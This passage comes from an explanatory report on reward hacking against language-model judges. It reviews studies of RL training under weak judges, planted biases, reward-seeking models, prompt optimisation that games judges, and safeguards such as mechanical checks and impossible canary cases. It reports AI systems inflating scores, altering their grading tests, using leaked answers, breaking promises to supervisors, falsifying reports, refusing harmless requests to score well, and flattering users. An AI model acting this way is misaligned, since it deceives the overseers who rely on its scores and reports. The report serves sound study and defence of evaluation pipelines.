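Mahmoud and colleagues trained on each subject twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 training steps, a reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers to 300 test questions per subject. The panel's grades did not influence the training.

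To separate real progress from judge error, they looked only at what the model had just gained. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not at the checkpoint before. Then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

At a rate of 65%, for instance, no panel member can see about two thirds of the latest apparent progress. Mahmoud and colleagues regard the rate as a lower bound because a single dissenting panel member keeps a credit out of the numerator.

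| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | False passes, as a share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

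At the first measurement, 39% of the new credits from GPT-4o-mini were already wrong. Its agreement on the untrained model's medical answers was 83%, which a team checking the judge beforehand might well have accepted. Overall agreement is higher because it includes all the criteria that the judge correctly leaves unmet, while errors concentrate in new credits, the verdicts that have just changed in the model's favour.

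The exploitation rate is a share, so it can rise because there are more false credits or because there are fewer real ones. A rise alone doesn't show that the answers got worse, which has to be checked against the reference scores.

### Which checkpoint the training judge would promote

Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions, and a team has to choose one to release. In all four runs, the training judge gave its highest score to the last checkpoint or to one within 25 steps of it. When the model was trained against the strong judge, that checkpoint was a reasonable choice, because the panel's score also peaked near the end. When it was trained against the weak judge, the panel's score peaked around the middle of training. A team could not have detected this difference from the training judge's score, and a gate that compared each checkpoint with the one before would have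 kept promoting new checkpoints.

Mahmoud and colleagues also scored the medical checkpoints on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the responses to 1,000 of its cases, so this check depended on neither the training judge nor the panel.

| Training step | Panel's score, weak training judge | HealthBench, weak training judge | HealthBench, strong training judge |
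|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper gives a quarter, but its scores work out at 19%.) With the strong judge, the score kept rising until step 350 and then stayed almost level.

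These losses are modest. The last checkpoint trained against the weak judge still beat the untrained model on both measures, so a gate that compared the two would have been right to promote it on this evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, but across the three sizes, choosing the checkpoint by the training judge's score gave up only 0.45 to 1.81% on the panel's score. The 32-billion model scored highest with the panel at its final checkpoint, so late training did it no visible harm. These scores measure how well answers satisfied a rubric. Judges who compared whole answers without a rubric often preferred the untrained model's, a separate problem that belongs with the discussion of better rubrics.

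Another weakness of the comparison between the judges is that GPT-OSS-120B's low exploitation rate may partly reflect mistakes it shares with the panel, which would go uncounted. On about 3,200 verdicts per subject from medical and science experts, it scored 80.2 and 80.1 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored about the same, between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. A team could easily dismiss a gap of four to six points in a one-off accuracy check, although the training runs turned out very differently.

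### What the weak judge got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs and had GPT-5.4 describe why each had occurred. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size:

- Partial satisfaction (36.0%). The criterion asks for several things and the answer supplies only some. In most of these cases the criterion joined two requirements with "and", and the judge checked one.
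- Implied content (34.6%). The answer never makes the required statement, but the judge infers it from the context. Or the answer makes a recommendation and leaves out the reason that the criterion also demands.
- Loose matching (29.4%). The answer covers the right topic without making the specific claim, or it mentions a related concept that the judge accepts as equivalent.

The judge had instructions to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it, but strict instructions evidently can't fully make up for a weak judge.

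The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The model increasingly produced the kinds of answers that the judge already tended to overrate, and had apparently not found a single phrase that earned the reward. Medical answers grew to about 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one, and a longer answer gives a lenient judge more material to match against a criterion. A language model sorted the errors, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

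### When the reference score collapses

The fall can be much larger. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained newer Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics from the same collection, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to questions outside the training data. The reference judge cost 20 times as much per token, so few teams would use it to grade every answer during training.

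The paper mainly studies a defence, but it also includes runs without one. In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the training judge's score kept climbing, reaching 72%. The gap between the two judges widened from 29 to 44 points. The reference score fell further in the science run, from 67.5% to roughly 46%.

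| Model size | Medical: peak reference score | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak reference score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

The winner's curse exaggerates these declines a little because each peak is the best of about 30 noisy measurements. It could account for part of the three-point drop in the first medical run, but hardly for the drops of 16 to 22 points in science.

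A constant difference in harshness can't make one judge's curve rise while the other's falls. If the training judge always scores ten points too high and the reference judge five points too low, the curves stay 15 points apart and move together. The same is true of direction, though not of distance, when each judge has fixed error rates. A judge that passes a share s of good outputs and a share f of bad ones has a pass rate of f + (s − f) × q, where q is the share of outputs that are good. If s − f differs between the judges, the gap between them can widen as quality rises, so a widening gap alone proves little. But as long as both judges pass good outputs more often than bad ones, both pass rates rise and fall with q. One curve can therefore fall while the other rises only if at least one judge's error rates have changed.

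This leaves open which judge's error rates changed. A reference judge that became unfairly strict as the model's style shifted would produce the same result, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot rule this out. They therefore looked at the answers. At step 600 of the medical run, 41.5% of the criteria were credited by the training judge but rejected by the reference judge, while the reverse happened for only 2.5%. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, so on this evidence the answers had deteriorated. In the science run, every late answer hit the length limit, which may explain some of the collapse, since a truncated answer can't satisfy criteria it never reached.

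It is unclear why the science score collapsed here when the panel's score under the weak judge fell only from 0.357 to 0.353 in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. The studies used different base models, training settings and test questions, and nobody has varied these one at a time. The studies are also not fully independent, because both came largely from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and both used the same rubric collection and the same weak judge, a small model from 2024. Nearly every setting had only one training run, and the trained models had at most 32 billion parameters. The studies show that a weak judge can misdirect training, but they are a poor guide to how much damage a team should expect with a current judge and a much larger model.

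### Planting a known bias

In those studies the judge's flaws came with the judge, so nobody could say in advance what they were or when the model would find them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaws themselves. Their training reward was

reward = score from an ordinary judge + 0.5 × bonus,

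where the bonus is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The ordinary judge's score, which they call the clean reward, shows how the answers fare without the bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks: following detailed instructions (VerInstruct) and answering health questions (HealthBench). Each run had one of four biases, in favour of particular words, a warm closing, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed layout.

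They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had both crossed a threshold. Since any threshold is arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset (range over thresholds) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
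| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | step 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Warm closing | not reported | none | not reported |
| Health | Warm closing | 1.02 | step 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |
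| Health | Layout | not reported | none | not reported |

The odds ratio compares answers from before exploitation began. It is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio of 1 means the feature and success were unrelated. At a ratio of 0.53, if 10% of unsuccessful answers contained self-praise, only about 5.6% of successful ones did.

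Within each task, the model exploited the bias sooner when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on quality spreads a feature that tends to appear in good answers, even before the bonus has much effect, and so makes it common enough for the bonus to amplify. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so training on quality discouraged it and the model took hundreds of steps longer to exploit it.

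The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each task has three data points, so unrelated quantities would fall in the predicted order in both tasks one time in 36. The order also does not hold between tasks, since the health model exploited its favoured words earlier than the instruction model did, despite a lower odds ratio.

If the explanation is right, the biases that training exploits first are among those that an accuracy check before training is least likely to reveal. A bias towards a feature of good answers, such as the support desk's closing confirmation, barely reduces the judge's agreement with human graders and may even increase it.

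Once exploitation had begun, the share of answers with the feature grew by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with the layout bias. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the layout only 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. A more capable model might not have had this difficulty.

The planted bonus was large, worth as much as half the maximum score from the ordinary judge, so Wang and colleagues also varied its size. For the favoured words on the health task, onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. Within this range, a smaller bonus delayed onset but did not prevent it.

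The model did not exploit the judge's bias in two of the eight settings, the warm closing on instructions and the layout on health questions. Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare in their tasks for the model to find. GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes. If each group has 16 answers and a feature appears in one answer in 10,000, only about one group in 600 contains it. The flaw was still in the reward, and a longer run or a prompt edit that made the feature more common might have exposed it. A training run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge has no exploitable bias.

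The effect on benchmark scores depended on the bias. Before training, the model scored 31.7 on a separate instruction benchmark and 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4. On the instruction task, all three biases that the model exploited left it worse than before training. On the health task, only self-praise made it worse. With the other two biases it improved slightly, but less than with an unbiased reward. A comparative gate would correctly promote such a model, and the team would never learn how much improvement the bias had prevented.

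The clean reward also came from a language model. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean reward by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close enough to support the study's finding of large divergences, but not to confirm small changes in quality.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model can pick up the judge's favoured words or its lenient reading of "and" without representing the judge. It may also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. This is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that has the goals its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

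To test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users', researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what the model was taught about both. They wrote thousands of fictional memos, articles and style guides in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader prefers one way of writing a list and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy writes code in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

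The method needs documents in which the two parties want different things. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else probably wanted the same thing. When the documents described conflicting preferences, the method correctly identified whom a model served in most tests on models the researchers had trained to please a particular party. It was less reliable for the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four task sets.

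Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over European law grew during training. Its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The growth was clear on two of the four main task sets and uncertain on the other two.

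They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if those preferences were swapped. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

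Training that rewarded cheating strengthened the models' tendency to change their coding style based on beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on programming tasks where they learned to alter the tests that graded them. In one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted the coding style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 to 15 points. None of the fictional documents mentioned altering tests, so gpt-oss-120b at least had apparently learned something broader than how to alter them.

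The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and training on fictional documents may change a model in unintended ways. The graders in such a run also include automatic tests, so the result isn't specific to language-model judges. The result does weaken an assumption behind the 2022 experiments, whose models were too weak to act on beliefs about the judge. If a promotion candidate has learned to do what it thinks its grader rewards, its pass rate may only reflect how it behaves when it expects to be graded. New test cases would not reveal this if they looked as much like graded work as the old ones.

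## What happens when only prompts and instructions are optimised?

Many teams use a model they can't retrain, so they improve their assistant by editing its prompt. An automated search for better prompts can raise a judge's pass rate without improving the assistant's work, although it can also produce real gains.

### How automated prompt search works

Most current methods use one language model to do the task and another to edit its instructions. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used a typical method called GEPA, which works in rounds:

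1. The program picks a prompt from a pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt.
2. The task model answers a small batch of training cases with that prompt (ten in these experiments), and the judge scores the answers.
3. The editing model reads the prompt, the answers and the scores, works out what went wrong and writes a new version.
4. The task model tries the new version on the same batch. If the average score rises, the program scores the new version on a separate validation set (50 cases) and adds it to the pool.

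The program usually continues from prompts that are the best so far on at least one validation case, which stops it from only refining a single early success. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. The winner's curse applies to that score because it is the highest of several noisy ones. Simpler systems keep one prompt and accept an edit if the pass rate doesn't fall.

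Prompt search takes little compute. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many answers from the task model to converge. Some methods also need no human labels, but Kleinkop et al. (2026) point out in *PromptOps* that such a search still depends on the quality of the judging model.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that a judge's scores can diverge from human ratings without any change to the weights. The same model served as author and judge. The judge scored a college application essay and commented on it, the author revised the essay, and the cycle ran five times for each of 23 essays. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores ended well above the human ratings, which levelled off and then fell. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay alone without the earlier exchange, gave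 scores close to the human ratings. The inflation therefore depended on the history that the author and judge shared. When they saw different amounts of that history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was no longer statistically significant. The effect was weaker with GPT-4.

A promotion gate normally makes a new call to its judge for each answer, which should avoid this problem. But an exploit that enters a prompt affects every later answer, whereas Pan and colleagues' loop changed only one essay at a time.

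### Three failures from commercial use

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of automated prompt optimisation at a company. The study covers ten test suites, each with 9 to 100 cases, and about fifty rounds of editing. Nine suites test the review of contracts and other commercial documents, and the tenth tests a judge that rates code quality. Wahi describes eleven kinds of failure, three of which show how optimisation can turn a scoring fault into a worse prompt or a false gain.

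The first case came from the compliance suites, where an agent has to decide whether a contract clause breaks a policy, quote the offending passage and explain its reasoning. A language model judges the explanation by comparing it with a human reviewer's. This judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so the optimiser made the agent open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

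Wahi may be going too far in regarding the whole gain as camouflage. The same judge had been failing correct explanations that used different words from the reference. In one case, the agent and the reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement. The agent said that the contractor couldn't control it, the reviewer said that it belonged in another type of contract, and the judge failed the agent. Adding the expected terms would therefore have helped some good explanations pass as well as bad ones, and we can't tell from the unchanged precision what share of the gain came from each. The size of the rise is also uncertain, because the two percentages probably come from different numbers of cases. No set of fewer than 20 cases can produce both, and the largest compliance suite has 19.

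The second failure happened while an optimiser was editing a judge's prompt. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the optimiser was meant to bring those ratings closer to reference scores. One edit replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for each missing one. The mean absolute error (the average distance from the reference scores) fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the gate promoted the edited prompt.

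This could happen because the error measure doesn't reward a judge for telling good code from bad. Suppose four pieces of code deserve 2, 3, 3 and 4. A lenient judge that gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5 ranks them correctly but has a mean error of 1.0. A program that gives everything a 3 has a mean error of 0.5.

In the third failure, the labels were wrong. A program turned reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, the program labelled the clause as compliant, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked it as a false alarm, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The agent's score improved because it had stopped checking for the required tax clauses.

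In some early runs, agents also found stored copies of the expected answers. Reported pass rates on the affected suites were 100%, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% in clean runs.

All of these accounts come from one author, Wahi, and the systems are internal, so nobody outside the company can check them. Every model came from one family, and each pass rate came from a single run. The cases are good evidence that such failures happen in ordinary commercial work, but little evidence of how often they happen, because Wahi noted them while pursuing other goals. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for a related activity, in which agents repeatedly rewrite code to improve a measured score. The score rose without a real gain in 73.8% of optimisations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another.

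### Exploits that the prompt spells out

Biddulph and Carroll ran more controlled experiments, because they knew in advance how each reward was flawed. In one task, a model links two words through a chain of common phrases, then lists reasons why each link might be invalid. The judge may reject links because of this list, so leaving out the criticism raises the score. In another, simulated users ask about delusional ideas, and agreeing earns a higher reward if the user trusts AI. In the third, the model answers multiple-choice questions, half of which hint at a wrong answer that the reward treats as correct.

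Optimising the prompt generally increased exploitation and lowered the true score, but in these runs the editing model had instructions to look for exploits. Without those instructions, the search still found the exploit easily in the multiple-choice task. In the other two tasks, which a language model grades, only one run in nine produced prompts that exploited the flaw more than 60% of the time. Biddulph and Carroll suspect that alignment training made the editing models reluctant. If so, how often a prompt search misleads its judge depends partly on which model writes the edits.

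A person can read a prompt, unlike a change to a model's weights. Most of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit openly, for example by telling the model not to include criticism. When another language model removed such passages from the word-chain prompts, the average true score rose from 0.392 to 0.492, and the rate of exploitation fell from 47% to 25%. The standard errors are up to 0.05 for the scores and 10 percentage points for the rates, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

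The model that removed the passages had a description of the exploit. When it had only a general definition of exploitation, the true score reached just 0.412, because the model did not identify an instruction to omit criticism as an exploit. It had no information that every user had asked for criticism. A person reviewing a prompt would likewise need to know what the task requires.

An instruction that looks wrong may also be useful. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) traced one instruction in a logic-puzzle prompt to a mistake by the model giving feedback. The instruction effectively banned the answer "unknown", which is sometimes correct. Accuracy improved anyway, because the task model usually gave that answer when it had stopped reasoning too early, so a reviewer who corrected the instruction would have made the results worse.

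### Attempts to repair the judge

If a search exploits a judge's errors, an obvious response is to improve the judge. Wahi tried this with the code-quality judge, which was too lenient. It gave one service 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1 because a memory leak would eventually crash it. It also described code as defensive when the code silently discarded every error. Wahi revised the judge's prompt and compared its ratings with reference scores for 54 code directories.

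| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with server memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for code with user-interface leaks | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
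| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rubric edits did not improve exact agreement. The sixth round left the rubric unchanged and told the judge to write its rationale before its score. Wahi explains that a model that gives the score first then generates reasons to support it. Writing the rationale first prevents this because there is no written score to support yet, whereas a judge may not follow an instruction to be stricter.

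The explanation is plausible, but the last change produced only five more correct directory ratings than round 5 and three more than the original rubric. Even if the new order corrected five ratings and spoiled none, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. The fall in mean error adds some support. Wahi considers a test with another model family the most valuable next step.

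These rounds also don't prove that rewriting a judge's instructions is futile. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) revised a judge's prompt and raised its agreement with human reviewers from 0.37 to 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It then froze the judge while an agent optimised the prompts of the models being graded. That judge only had to accept or reject a text, which may be easier to teach than a five-point scale.

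Wahi's judge also did much better on the cases used to tune it. It matched 80% of the scores on a tuning set of 15 directories (Wahi gives the size as ten in one place) but only 51.9% on all 54. If the 54 include those 15 and the judge rated them the same way both times, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting is one likely reason for the drop. The drop may also partly reflect a change in who supplied the labels, since human engineers had scored only 15 of the directories and a model tuned to their scores had labelled the other 39. A team that screens a judge before use should test it on cases not used to tune it.

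### Mechanical checks that outrank a model's approval

Wahi concluded that a language model's verdict should be advice and built a system called PROCTOR around that idea. One model diagnoses the failed cases, a second drafts an edit, and a third, the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of them can run tests or change the prompt, which only a coordinating agent can do. Every edit goes through three stages:

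1. Mechanical checks reject an edit that adds more than one example or changes more than two instructions (five if the diagnosis calls for restructuring). They also reject an edit that tells the assistant to read files, search or run commands, or that breaks the prompt's required format.
2. The Teacher judges whether the edit will generalise, fits the prompt's structure, is concise and asks for something that the assistant can do.
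3. The coordinator applies the edit, reruns the training cases and keeps the edit only if the pass rate is at least as high as before.

The Teacher can't overrule a mechanical rejection. Running the mechanical checks before the full evaluation also saves money, since the checks cost almost nothing and the evaluation is expensive. In one run on 100 cases, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing used about 15,000 tokens, while running the suite used about 45 million.

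PROCTOR recorded 13 rejections or reversals in about fifty rounds:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the assistant to use tools | 3 |
| Edit added too many examples | 2 |
| Placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed a test that should be impossible | 1 |

All six edits that lowered the pass rate had passed the mechanical checks and received the Teacher's approval, and one of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the cases evidently caught problems that both earlier stages had missed. Some other entries are less impressive. The model that drafted edits could add up to three examples, but the check allowed only one, so the two rejections for too many examples look like a conflict between PROCTOR's own rules. Wahi also writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught the placeholder.

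PROCTOR's mechanical rules would probably have let through two of the failures described above. The vocabulary preamble and the deletion of the tax rules could both have fit within the limits, kept the prompt's format and raised the pass rate. The final comparison of pass rates is mechanical, but in many suites a language model's verdicts or faulty labels can determine those rates. Only the Teacher could have rejected these edits, and it is a language model reading text that another model wrote to get its approval.

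Wahi admits much of this. The checks catch only problems that someone anticipated. A rejected edit can go back for revision up to three times, and the drafting model retains each objection, so it may learn what the Teacher accepts without finding a better edit. PROCTOR also has no mechanical way to handle a judge that rejects correct reasoning in unfamiliar words or ranks trivial faults above serious ones. In one case, a judge failed an agent for flagging an illegal three-year term instead of a stray semicolon.

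Limiting the size of a prompt edit doesn't limit its effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares prompt search with picking the best of n answers, where n limits how far the output distribution can move. Prompt length provides no useful limit of this kind, because a single line can change every answer.

A mechanical rule also can't distinguish memorisation from real knowledge of the field. Suppose an edit adds a maximum contract term of 24 months. This limit will hold for new contracts if it comes from a published standard, but it may not if the optimiser inferred it from three failed cases. The text of the edit is the same in both cases. PROCTOR leaves the Teacher to decide whether an edit is memorisation or real knowledge.

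### Test cases that nobody should pass

One of PROCTOR's safeguards came from a mistake in a suite of 47 contract cases. The expected answer for one case treated a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, so passing the case exposed the runs in which agents had found stored answers. Wahi now recommends planting one such case in each suite and investigating any perfect score.

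This check works however the answers leaked, but it won't catch an agent that deliberately fails the planted case. It is also unlikely to reveal a prompt that raises the judge's scores only through its wording, since that prompt doesn't supply the impossible answer. In a suite of nine cases, one impossible case limits an honest agent to 89%, so a team should leave it out of the pass rate that the gate uses. The team should also leave it out of the failures shown to the editing model, which may otherwise try to write a rule that satisfies it.

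### Gains on cases the search had not seen

Wahi's best evidence of real improvement comes from a suite of 100 contract cases. PROCTOR used 81 for training and held out the other 19, which the models that proposed edits never saw. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. Wahi thinks such similar rises are unlikely to be a coincidence.

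The gains, however, were nine cases out of 81 and two out of 19. Rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved its result by at most one case, so a gain of two is weak evidence. The held-out set was still the largest in the study, where most had four to eight cases. A gain on held-out cases is evidence against memorisation, but the same kind of judge scored both sets, so wording that merely suits the judge would raise both pass rates.

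A larger study gives better evidence that prompt search can help. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) applied GEPA to an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. A wrong answer scored zero. For a correct answer, the score depended mainly on whether each cited page existed, was relevant and supported the claim. Language models judged relevance and support. The search used 24 training and 24 validation tasks, and the final test used 500 other tasks on topics that appeared in neither set.

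The best prompt gained 0.202 on the validation tasks and 0.079 on the 500 new ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two more searches with different random seeds also produced clear gains, and the average gain across the three searches was 0.107. In the first search, scores rose on 287 of the new tasks and fell on 147.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.202 and 0.079 to choosing the winning prompt on a small, noisy validation set. The numbers fit this reasonably well. Given the variation they report, the gain measured on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065, so picking the best of six equally good edits would inflate the result by about 0.08. Memorisation seems a weaker explanation. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of memorised questions and answers from the training tasks, but the prompt gained only 0.090 on those questions.

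They also tested whether the prompt raised scores only by appealing to the original judges. On 12 of the new tasks, the gain was 0.129 with a judge from another company and 0.069 with the original judges. The sample is very small, but it gives no sign that the gain depended on the original judges.

Prompts gained 0.075 on new tasks when the optimiser saw separate comments on links, relevance and support, but lost 0.021 when it saw only a single overall score. Each figure is an average of just two searches. Under the theory of adaptive reuse, detailed feedback is a danger because it reveals more about the test cases, but it also helps the optimiser find what to fix. The useful lessons were fairly simple, such as giving each claim its own citation and checking that the page supports it. A version of the prompt without the memorised answers achieved 57% of the gain on 100 new tasks, though this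 smaller gain was not statistically significant on its own.

Optimised prompts may still be partly specific to the judge used to tune them. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) reports that, on legal questions, prompts tuned to a lenient judge worked better with a strict judge than prompts tuned to a strict judge worked with a lenient one. With the strict judge, they sometimes beat the prompts tuned to it.

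### When automated researchers optimise against several tests

The automated researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) changed models' weights rather than searching for better prompts, but they followed a similar cycle of proposing a change, seeing its score and building on the best results. The study also measured unusually well how far the gains held elsewhere.

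Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure in small models, such as deception and obeying instructions hidden in documents. For each failure, they tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score was the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement it achieved on each benchmark, so it scored zero if any single benchmark did not improve. The gains from the best methods carried over to an unseen benchmark and to audits in which another model invented new scenarios.

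Optimising for a single benchmark worked much less well. One team of agents developed a method that achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on a benchmark for hidden instructions, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two related benchmarks. Three other teams each worked on one benchmark for resisting harmful requests, and their winning methods produced almost no average change on the benchmarks the teams hadn't used. The easiest way to score well on such a benchmark is to refuse more of all kinds of requests. On one of them, methods that a separate check rejected for refusing harmless requests had achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 28.6% for accepted methods.

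Even with several benchmarks, the last gains in score brought little further benefit. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the rankings, using a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. For deception, the lowest-ranked method scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For hidden instructions, the corresponding audit scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. They tested only four methods for each failure, so they can't tell whether the benefit stopped or merely slowed.

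The agents also sometimes tried to get better scores by chance. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method. One of these resubmissions ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, although the method already worked well. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 attempts.

Alongside the improvements, the ability to follow instructions declined for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them, but every one passed the gate. A method failed only if the 95% confidence interval for its score on a test of general ability was entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this required a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

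## What have public model releases shown?

The loops described so far ran in experiments or in companies whose systems outsiders can't inspect. Public releases affect far more people, and in a few cases we know which scores looked good, what the company decided and how the problem was discovered. None of the best-known cases involves a single language-model judge with a pass threshold, so each is relevant to only part of the question.

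| Case | What the score measured | Grader | What the score influenced | How the divergence came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Performance on test sets, and users' reactions in a trial | Automated evaluations and ChatGPT users | Whether to release the update | Behaviour in the first days of general use |
| Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, April 2025 | How often people preferred the model's answers | Human voters | The ranking that Meta advertised | Comparison of the ranked version with the released one |
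| SWE-bench Verified, 2024–2026 | Share of programming tasks solved | Automated software tests | Comparisons between models, and labs' tracking of capabilities | Reviews by software maintainers, and audits of the tests |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days later. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

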